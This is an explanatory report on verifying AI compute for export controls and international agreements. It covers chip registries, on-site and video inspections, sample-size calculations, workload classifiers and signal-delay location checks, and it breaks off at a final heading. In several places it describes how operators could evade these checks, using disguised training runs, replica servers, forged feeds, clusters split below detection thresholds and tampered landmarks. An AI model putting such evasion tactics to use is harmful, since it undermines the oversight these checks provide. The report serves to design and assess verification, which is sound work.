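# Tools for verifying AI compute, and how much each can detect

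## What has to be verified and how detection limits are stated

Verifying AI compute means checking claims about how many AI chips a company or country has, where they are, and what they are computing. Export controls depend on these checks because a government that bars certain buyers from getting advanced chips has to find out whether they get them anyway. Proposed international agreements on AI also depend on them, since a state may be unwilling to hold back its own AI projects if it has only a rival's promise to do the same. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

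### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia. Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert their counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Operators connect thousands of chips into a cluster so that they can work on one job together. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters.

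AI chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training makes a model. The chips run text or other data through the network (the forward pass), calculate how each of the network's internal numbers should change to improve the result (the backward pass), and then change them. Inference uses a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question, and needs only the forward pass. According to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. An operator can spread that extra work over time or do less of it, but can't train the model without it.

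The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons for checking chips rather than the data and algorithms that AI also needs. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold and an inspector can count. One company, TSMC, also makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

A verifier may want to know how many chips an operator has, where they are or what they are used for. To check the number, it can compare the operator's records with those of manufacturers and sellers, or send people to count the chips. Chips and workloads that the operator has reported to the verifier are called declared compute, and the rest are undeclared.

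Inspectors can check a chip's location in person or remotely. Remote checks rely on attestation, a statement that the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity or configuration. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, times the chip's replies to estimate the chip's maximum distance from the server.

Use is harder to establish, since a verifier can know where a building is without knowing what runs inside it. One source of evidence is telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Sensors outside the chip can also measure its power. A workload classifier is a program that uses such measurements to infer whether the chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable between chips. In a replay, the verifier re-runs a sample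 of the declared work to check whether it gives the recorded result.

Counting chips alone may not be enough to verify a limit on how they are used, because a company could meet or break the limit with the same chips in the same building. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies log every job on their chips and publish the share of computing time that goes to each purpose, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In their illustrative disclosure, 64% goes to research that makes AI more capable, and they discuss capping that share at 15%.

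### Who checks whom

The verifier is the party that checks, which may be a regulator, a treaty body, a rival state, or a chip maker acting for a government. The operator is the party that runs the chips and is accountable for them. Much of the literature calls the party being checked the "prover".

In export control, the verifier is typically the exporting government and the operator is a foreign buyer. The verifier mostly needs to establish quantity and location, including whether the chips arrived at the approved site and are still there. The exporting government has some leverage because it can attach conditions before a chip ships. How the chips are used can also matter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that US controls on high-end chips cover over a dozen countries and affect harmless customers as well as the military ones they target.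 Good checks on use might let the US government replace country-wide bans with narrower restrictions.

An agreement between rival states is harder to verify. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral deal. Each government would then be both verifier and operator, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Some checks, such as satellite photography, need no permission. Others need the other side's cooperation, but a state that opens its data centers to a rival's instruments may expose military work or the models themselves. The rival could also build a backdoor into the instruments, and the host could tamper with them.

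Experts disagree widely about whether hardware-based verification is feasible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some expect chip-based verification between states to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the approaches they survey need years of research before anyone could deploy them, though they think giving inspectors physical access can often make up for missing technology.

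### Four claims that all have to hold

Take an invented operator that declares one cluster of 20,000 chips and states that the cluster spent the spring training a medical model. Baker and colleagues, who also sort the available tools into six layers, divide the verifier's task into four subgoals. Applied to this operator, they come to the following claims:

1. **Declared work is accurate.** The cluster really did train that medical model, from the data and code in the declaration.
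2. **Declared work is compliant.** The model, as honestly described, also satisfies the rules.
3. **Known clusters hide no other work.** The 20,000 chips did not spend part of the spring on another large model that the operator left out.
4. **No hidden clusters exist.** The operator has no further large stock of chips somewhere else.

Only the compliance claim can be false when the operator's declarations are accurate and complete. For example, an operator might openly declare a model and hope nobody notices that it lacked a required approval.

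If all four claims are true, no large-scale computing went into a violation. But an operator who wants to cheat needs only one gap in verification. Suppose a set of tools would catch a false training record 95% of the time and a hidden cluster 30% of the time. A sensible operator would hide a cluster, so the overall detection rate (the share of real violations that the tools flag) would be about 30%, however good the replay of training records is. Baker and colleagues note that the easiest violation to hide may also be the most expensive, which could push the operator towards a riskier one. They also note that an operator could combine a small hidden cluster with a little undeclared work on known chips, so that neither looks large. They suggest a safety margin for that, such as setting the threshold for each claim at half the amount that counts as a violation overall.

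"Large-scale" here loosely means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Tools that rely on samples and approximations can fail to distinguish smaller violations from statistical noise.

### The forms a detection limit takes

A detection limit is the boundary past which a tool's authors or testers don't claim detection. Some call it a ceiling or a breaking point. Detection limits come in several forms that are not interchangeable.

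Some detection limits are stated as the smallest facility a tool can reliably detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts reliable detection by satellite at above 10 megawatts of power, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It calls the size at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". A satellite might well find a site with 6,000 chips, but not reliably. Whether this is good enough depends on the smallest violation that matters, which may be shrinking. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out one large training run. If those chips are about as fast as an H100, each site falls below the satellite limit.

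The detection limit of a location check based on signal delay is stated in kilometres. The delay gives a maximum distance between the chip and a landmark server, so the check places the chip somewhere within a circle around that server. A radius of 500 kilometres may be small enough to show which continent the chip is on but too large to show which side of a border.

For a workload classifier, the limit is usually stated as a detection rate, which means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of permitted cases that the tool wrongly flags. Raising the detection rate also raises the false-alarm rate. Rahman and Tajdari give their classifier an adjustable threshold, so a regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms in order to miss less, while a cloud company would prefer fewer false alarms to avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

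A detection limit can also be stated as a condition of trust, such as "if the readings are genuine". Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if the operator cannot tamper with the chip's readings or replace them with false ones. That condition is hard to meet at present. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a well-equipped adversary can modify the GPUs. If the readings are forged, a stated detection rate of 99% no longer holds, even approximately.

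Nuclear inspectors have long combined size and detection rate in a single requirement. According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, a sampling plan in nuclear safeguards aims to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of material with a required probability. A similar requirement for chips might be "a 90% chance of noticing that 5,000 H100-equivalents are missing".

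### What "98% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a tool labels correctly. In an invented example, a verifier has 10,000 readings from a set of chips, 200 taken while the chips were training a forbidden model and 9,800 taken while they were doing permitted work.

| Case | Violations flagged, of 200 | False alarms, of 9,800 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
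| A working classifier, training undisguised | 196 | 196 | 98.0% |
| The same classifier, training disguised | 100 | 196 | 97.0% |

The useless program and the good program have the same accuracy. Half of the good program's alarms are false because permitted readings are much more common than forbidden ones. When the operator starts to disguise the training, the good program's detection rate drops from 98% to 50%, but its accuracy changes by only one percentage point.

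Rahman and Tajdari report 98.2% accuracy across their test runs, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of about 3.1%. Training made up 867 of their 1,404 runs. If training instead accounted for one reading in a hundred, 10,000 readings would produce about 99 correct alarms and 303 false ones at those rates, so about three in four alarms would be false. Each reading covers only 30 seconds, and a verifier would presumably gather many before accusing anyone, which would reduce the risk of a false accusation. More readings don't help much, though, if the false alarms keep coming from one unusual but permitted job.

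The test conditions matter as much as the detection rates. A held-out test uses cases that the developers kept out of the tool's development, such as a new chip model or a new disguise. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest trial, the attacker designed disguises with knowledge of the previous classifier's internals. A new classifier trained on examples of these disguises caught all of them, but it caught 43–87% of the held-out disguises of the same kind. The held-out range is the better guide to how well the classifier would detect an operator using a new disguise.

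### Four grades of evidence

A *reasoned estimate* is argued from known facts, without testing the tool. The 10-megawatt satellite limit is one example. Koopmanschap and Barten take the figure from earlier work and reason from what sets data centers apart from ordinary buildings, mainly their cooling equipment. A sensible estimate of this kind can still be off by a large factor.

A *laboratory test on cooperative cases* measures how well a tool works when nobody is trying to fool it. For example, the first classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built averaged 97.6% accuracy on ordinary jobs that they had held out of its development. This result shows that the classifier can handle unfamiliar jobs, but not how well it would work against someone trying to fool it.

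In a *test against an adversary*, somebody tries to defeat the tool. That same first classifier caught between 6% and 96% of the first disguised workloads, depending on the disguise. The researchers improved it over five rounds and concluded that the defender has the structural advantage. But they designed both the disguises and the defences, and such a test is only as demanding as the attackers make it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) accepts that telemetry reliably reveals training by an honest operator, but argues that no improvement to the classifier will detect training by a dishonest one who has mastered a certain kind of disguise and accepts slower training.

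*Field use* means that someone has applied the tool to real chips or sites. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI has catalogued large data centers from permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the catalog covers sites with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Field use shows that a method works at real scale and cost, but it doesn't automatically outrank an adversarial test, because the operators may have had no reason to hide. The 15% isn't a detection rate, because Epoch AI looked only for facilities large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, and the other 85% includes sites it never tried to find.

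## Counting chips through records, inspections and random samples

AI chips are easiest to count before they leave the factory, because very few factories can make them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

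This concentration lets a verifier count the same chips in more than one way. Each model of AI chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks, so a packaging plant that left chips out of its reports would also have to explain where the memory went. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to hide. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production at the few plants involved.

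None of this helps with chips that have already been sold. Millions are in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central effort to track them.

### From factory to rack

A chip registry is a central list of AI chips that records each chip's serial number, owner and location. In Scher and Thiergart's version, operators register the chips they hold and a regulator updates the list whenever a chip changes hands. They rate a registry as highly feasible within a year.

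For new chips, the entries would start at the plant. Suppose a plant reports 1,000 finished chips. A server builder reports putting them into 125 servers, a distributor reports shipping 125 servers, and a data center reports receiving 110. Both sides report every handover, so the verifier can see that 15 servers, holding 120 chips, disappeared between the distributor and the data center.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a market in which some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Supermicro, and some from the many small resellers around the world that are supplied by a few big distributors. Following every chip through this network isn't practical, so they propose tracing a random sample. For each sampled chip, an auditor would match the export licence against the invoice, the carrier's tracking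 data, the bill of lading (the document that travels with the cargo) and the warehouse's receiving report.

They rate this method's effectiveness as low. Companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures, and once a foreign firm owns the chips, tracing them may require the firm's records and its government's cooperation. The method mostly catches operators with low to moderate sophistication.

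The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, can use its export filings to add up the chips a customer has received over time, but the filings don't show which chips the customer still has. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centers in a special approval programme, though it could extend that requirement to others.

Even crude trade records can reveal possible smuggling when two countries' figures disagree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such a gap is weaker evidence than a missing serial number, because two countries' customs figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling. Shipment-level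 records provide stronger evidence, but the totals they identify are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million altogether.

### How much of the world's stock is accounted for

Without a registry, the best public count comes from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in that count (78%) have a known owner, while Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15%. They write "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the same 20.2 million as a total in H100-equivalents, and its *Changelog* (2026) describes an error of one million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the total. Newer chips are faster than an H100, so the number of physical chips is probably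 smaller.

"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did, which was to estimate who owns the 15.7 million units without following them by serial number. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the researchers estimate total sales from company earnings, analysts and press reports, then divide the total among owners using similar sources. Most of the figures are based on revenue that chip sellers record when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. The estimates don't include which country a chip is in.

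Epoch AI's coverage of locations has grown a lot since the 15% figure. It was 26% of global AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026 and, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 44% across 86 sites in September. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the total is an estimate, and the catalog may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. The 20.2 million total is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's chips through its supplier Broadcom reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

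Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a verifier with full access to their records could account for most of it. The rest is harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 4.5 million H100-equivalents as untraced. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners, which include smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

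A million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents would fill 200 sites of 5,000 H100s each, and Scher and Thiergart worry that sites of that size could be combined for one large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. I would not rely on it, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and a known owner can move its chips or resell them.

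A sales-based count can credit smuggled chips to a known owner long after the chips have left, because many of them had a legitimate first buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends largely on a guess about how much diversion is detected, which Epoch AI puts at anywhere from 10% to 80%.

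### What an inspector checks at a site

Inspectors check whether the chips on the list are in the building. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the operator first sends the export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. On site, the inspectors pick a random sample of chips, read the serial numbers and compare them with the records. They photograph what they find and report any discrepancies.

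However, a serial number is only a label. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro over an alleged scheme to send servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment describes inspectors being shown non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone. Fortune (2026) values the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion and reports that one of the accused, the company's co-founder, has pleaded not guilty.

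Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment works, look for tampered labels and confirm the identity of the people showing them around. They also suggest a stronger test, attestation, in which the operator switches on a chip in front of the inspector and the chip signs with a secret key that a replica would not have. Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so they would screen chips by serial number and use attestation to confirm the results.

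They rate on-site inspection as highly effective, by which they mean that even a well-resourced group with state backing would find it difficult to evade. The rating is their judgement rather than a test result, and the Supermicro allegations suggest that an inspection's effectiveness depends on how thorough the inspectors are.

Inspections also take a lot of labour. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave the agency short of resources. They propose reserving site visits for high-risk exports and letting accredited private auditors do some of the work. That would ease the staffing problem, but BIS would first have to create an accreditation system.

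### Inspecting by video or by post

Video lets a verifier inspect a site remotely. The verifier can install fixed cameras, or one of the operator's employees can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. Nuclear inspectors already use fixed cameras in tamper-indicating housings.

Avellar and Grunewald give both kinds of video a medium rating because an operator could stage the scene or replace the live feed with a synthetic one. As safeguards, they suggest cameras that sign their footage, cameras that watch each other, and unpredictable requests such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. For fixed installations, they also suggest laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so an operator would have to fool several independent systems at once. They report no trial of these safeguards against a capable forger, so the detection rate is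 not yet known.

Alternatively, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff would check each chip and send it back. The short deadline makes it harder to retrieve a chip from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald rate this option highly too, though embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped serial number or a replica. They suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

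### How many chips to check

Checking every chip in a large data center would take weeks, but a random sample is often enough to detect missing chips. Suppose the operator declares N chips, d of them are missing, and the inspector checks n chosen at random.

Write C(N, n) for the number of different samples of n chips that the inspector could draw from N. A sample misses the violation only if all n chips come from the N − d that are still there, and there are C(N − d, n) such samples. Every sample is equally likely, so the chance of missing the violation is C(N − d, n) divided by C(N, n). The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

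P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

For an operator that declares 10,000 chips, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Chips missing, of 10,000 | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 100 | 69 | 227 | 294 |
| 10 | 670 | 2,056 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |

Small losses take more work to detect than large ones. If each check took ten minutes, 294 checks would take 49 hours and 2,588 would take about 431 hours.

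When the sample is a small part of the stock, the number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If 1% are missing, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection whether the stock is 10,000 chips or a million. A national verifier could therefore do well with one large sample drawn from all sites. It would need only about 460 checks for a 90% chance of noticing that 5,000 H100s are missing from a million, although those checks might be spread over dozens of buildings.

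Faster chips raise the number of checks needed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so about 2,170 TPUv7s provide the capacity of 5,000 H100s. Detecting the loss of that many from a stock of a million TPUv7s takes about 1,060 checks for the same 90% chance. A verifier that sets its threshold in computing capacity therefore has to convert that threshold into a number of physical chips before choosing a sample.

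Return requests are a light burden if BIS spreads one sample over a whole country's chips, but not if it wants a sensitive test of each cluster. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the requests would add little to the work of replacing faulty chips, and cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, about 45 chips a year would need replacing in a cluster of 10,000. A 95% chance of detecting 100 missing chips would require sending in 294, more than six times as many. Sending in five would give about a 5% chance.

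### When the check is wrong or the operator sees it coming

The figures in the table assume that every check gives the right result. If inspectors recognise each replica only half the time, independently, they need about 590 checks instead of 294 for a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 replicas among 10,000 chips.

Assuming independence is optimistic, since replicas from the same source probably look alike. If there is a 30% chance that the inspectors' method can recognise them, the detection rate can't exceed 30%, even if the inspectors check all 10,000. Near that limit, the verifier gains more from a better check, such as attestation, than from a bigger sample.

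Registry errors can also cause false alarms. If an honest operator with 10,000 chips replaced 45 faulty ones during the year and forgot to update the registry, a random sample of 294 would have about a 74% chance of including at least one mismatch. The verifier could cut the false-alarm rate to about 4% by raising an alarm only when it finds four or more mismatches. But if 100 other chips were missing, this rule would catch the operator only about 62% of the time. Keeping the registry up to date would restore the detection rate with less work than checking hundreds more chips.

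The sample has to be random, because an operator who knows which 294 chips the inspector will choose can make sure that those are present, and the detection rate falls to zero. The same happens if the records place the missing chips in rooms the inspector can't enter. So the inspector has to draw from the whole list, at a point when the operator no longer has time to move chips between sites. Between rival states, the host may also suspect that the inspector picked a sensitive rack deliberately and only claimed the choice was random. Both sides could contribute to the random number so that neither controls the draw.

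### How nuclear inspectors sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the same logic to nuclear material. For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kilograms, and the amount in each container determines how many containers would have to be missing to reach it.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. Four missing containers would make up a significant quantity, and inspectors would need to check about 437 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four missing. If each container held half a kilogram, 16 would have to be missing, and about 133 checks would be enough. The required probability is a policy choice, as it is for chips, and raising it from 50% to 95% roughly quadruples the work.

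Chips are in some ways easier to sample than plutonium, because each one can be identified individually and an inspector doesn't have to weigh it or measure its composition. But the threshold for how many missing chips matter is less stable. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, so an agreement would have to lower its threshold over time. Halving the threshold roughly doubles the required sample, as long as the sample remains a small part of the stock.

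The IAEA's history also shows the limits of checking only what a state declares. Avellar and Grunewald write that the agency's reliance on inspecting known facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to judge each state on a wider range of information. Sampling from a chip registry has the same limitation, because it can show that registered chips are missing but can't detect chips that were never registered.

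### The boxes at Megaspeed

The best-documented attempt to count one buyer's chips involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. It rents computing power to Chinese customers, which US rules permit if the chips stay outside China. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether some of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling partly because two counts of its Nvidia chips differ by about 50,000. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, which Bloomberg analysed and Thairath Online summarised, indicate that the company imported around 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to a report quoted in *Diversion and resale*. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because the other chips could be in transit, in storage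 or at a site Nvidia hadn't visited, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted.

A BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia in September 2024, according to an Arabic summary of a New York Times report. People familiar with the visit told the newspaper that Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, which made officials worry that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the visit. Officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

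In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police later carried out an on-site check. This timeline comes from a joint statement by the US Justice and Commerce departments, reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list*.

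Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to check its chips, and that Nvidia's staff got the impression "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (Associated Press, 2026). Nvidia's top lawyer then stopped sales. Huang said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China but was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang had earlier claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. She disputed that claim, saying that some of the chips had reportedly turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

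In November 2026, before a court had settled the question, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on a trade blacklist, as the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP reported in *Mỹ đưa Megaspeed vào danh sách đen*.

Nvidia did not have the right to open every box. With that right, it would have needed only a small sample. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips really were missing, an inspector who could demand to see any seven at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding that at least one was gone. Attestation would not have solved this problem, because a chip has to be running before it can sign anything, and Huang told the senators that servers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them.

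## Identifying a chip and estimating its location from signal delay

Once an operator has connected a chip to the internet, a verifier can check on it remotely by determining which chip is answering and how far away it could be. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared several ways to do this and recommended timing the chip's replies to trusted servers.

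Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing. A GPS receiver can find its position to within about 3 to 100 metres, while timing has errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. But with GPS, the verifier would have to trust the position that the chip reports, and IAPS cites researchers who spent only about $200 on forging the signals. GPS also often doesn't work inside data centers. Timing is harder to fake because no operator can make a signal travel faster than light.

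### How the timed exchange works

The landmark server checks a chip in four steps:

1. The server picks a random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server notes when the signature arrives.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip. Only the matching secret key could have produced a valid signature.

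The random number, or challenge, has to be new each time, because otherwise the operator could replay a stored reply. It also has to be unpredictable, because if the operator could guess it, the chip could reply before the challenge arrived and seem closer than it is.

Recent AI chips already contain suitable keys. Intel (2026), which runs a service for checking such signatures, lists Nvidia's H100 and B200 as supported. The method would therefore probably need new software but no new hardware.

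To turn the time into a distance, write d for the distance between the server and the chip, v for the speed of the signal and T for the measured round-trip time. The signal covers the distance twice, which takes 2d/v. Queues in the network and the signing itself take some extra time, e. So T = 2d/v + e, and d = v × (T − e) / 2. The server doesn't know e, but e can't be negative, which gives an upper limit:

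distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in a fibre-optic cable. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance to the chip at vacuum speed, or about 100 kilometres at fibre speed.

Suppose a company in Singapore has bought export-controlled chips, and the verifier has a landmark server in the city. The Chinese province of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away. If a chip replies after 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres of the server at the speed of light in optical fibre, or 600 at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it can't be in Hainan. If it replies after 25 milliseconds, the limit in fibre is 2,500 kilometres. The chip could then be in Hainan, or in Singapore on a slow connection.

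If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of that server. It could be in Singapore or Malaysia, since Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 kilometres away. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometres of that server, which rules out Singapore. Each reply puts the chip inside a circle around one server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

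### What extra delay does

An operator can slow a reply down, which widens the circle of possible locations, but the chip's true position stays inside it. Over fibre, a chip in Hainan can never answer a server in Singapore in less than 20 milliseconds. A busy network might delay one reply from a chip in Singapore beyond that limit, but the next might arrive within it, so the verifier can send many requests and use only the fastest reply.

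If the key is secure and the assumed signal speed is high enough, this check never clears a chip that is in a forbidden place. Its only errors are false alarms, in which a permitted chip replies too slowly to prove where it is. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit, past which the verifier treats the chip's location as unproven, which would give an honest operator a reason to provide a fast connection.

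A slow reply is only weak evidence of smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that a very wide circle of possible locations, perhaps covering the whole globe, could be a warning sign. But ordinary connections can be just as slow. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, a signal could reach a chip 35,600 kilometres away and return in 356 milliseconds. Since no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, this measurement can't rule out any location.

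Some of the delay comes from congestion, which changes from moment to moment, so repeated measurements can remove much of it. They don't remove the delay from indirect routes, which depend on how networks connect and what agreements their owners have made. In one of IAPS's examples, traffic from Moscow to New York travels about 11,050 kilometres through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, compared with 7,500 in a straight line.

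### Which speed to assume

Assuming that signals travel at fibre speed is safe only if the operator has no faster link. Radio and laser links can carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, although IAPS thinks that using them to beat the check would take a lot of effort and might not work. A verifier that assumes vacuum speed avoids this risk, but more chips that are where the operator says they are will fail the check.

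An example from IAPS shows how much the choice of speed can matter. A chip in Tokyo responds to a landmark in Osaka with an average one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which excludes China. At vacuum speed, the radius grows to 1,400 kilometres and includes Shanghai, about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the measurement can no longer show that the chip is outside China. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS estimated that such failures might occur in more than half of cases at vacuum speed.

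Other methods assume a speed below that of fibre. A common figure for the internet is four-ninths of the speed of light, or about 133 kilometres per millisecond. This allows for typical detours and gives smaller circles, but the circles are no longer guaranteed to contain the chip. An operator with a direct private line could reply sooner than the assumed speed allows, which would make the chip seem closer than it is. IAPS found that the published methods generally assume no operator will do this.

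Methods that reduce the circles to a single best guess are also vulnerable to added delay. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers shifted a machine's estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 26% chance of being detected. For a verifier that only wants to rule out forbidden places, using the whole area where the circles overlap is safer than using a best guess.

### Where to put the landmarks

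The time limit for each landmark depends on its distance from the nearest forbidden place. IAPS gives the approximate distances for the first two rows below.

| Landmark | Forbidden place | Distance | Time limit at fibre speed | Time limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
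| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13.3 ms |

A chip in Singapore can respond within its delay limit even on a mediocre connection. A chip in Gdańsk would need a nearby landmark and a short network route to it, and even a millisecond spent signing the challenge would matter. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an operator who found a way to sign faster could then make the chip seem closer than it is.

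IAPS proposes a few landmarks for each region far from China and Russia, such as South America or Western Europe, and one for each major city or subregion in places such as East Asia and Eastern Europe. It expects a few dozen to be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. According to AI Frontiers, fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide.

In 2024 IAPS expected that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald estimate $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network, plus up to $1 million for developing the chip's software. Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the $2.5 billion value of the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme.

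Landmarks can also give false measurements because someone has taken them over or recorded their positions wrongly. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a system designed to work even when some participants are dishonest. In its baseline test, the system located machines to within 100 kilometres across much of the area it covered.

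For export control, every landmark can be in a permitted country, since a fast reply to any one of them is enough to show that a chip is somewhere permitted. An agreement between rival states is harder to verify, because the verifier may need to check chips inside the rival's territory. The landmarks would then have to be close to those chips, where the rival could most easily tamper with the landmarks.

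### Tests on real machines

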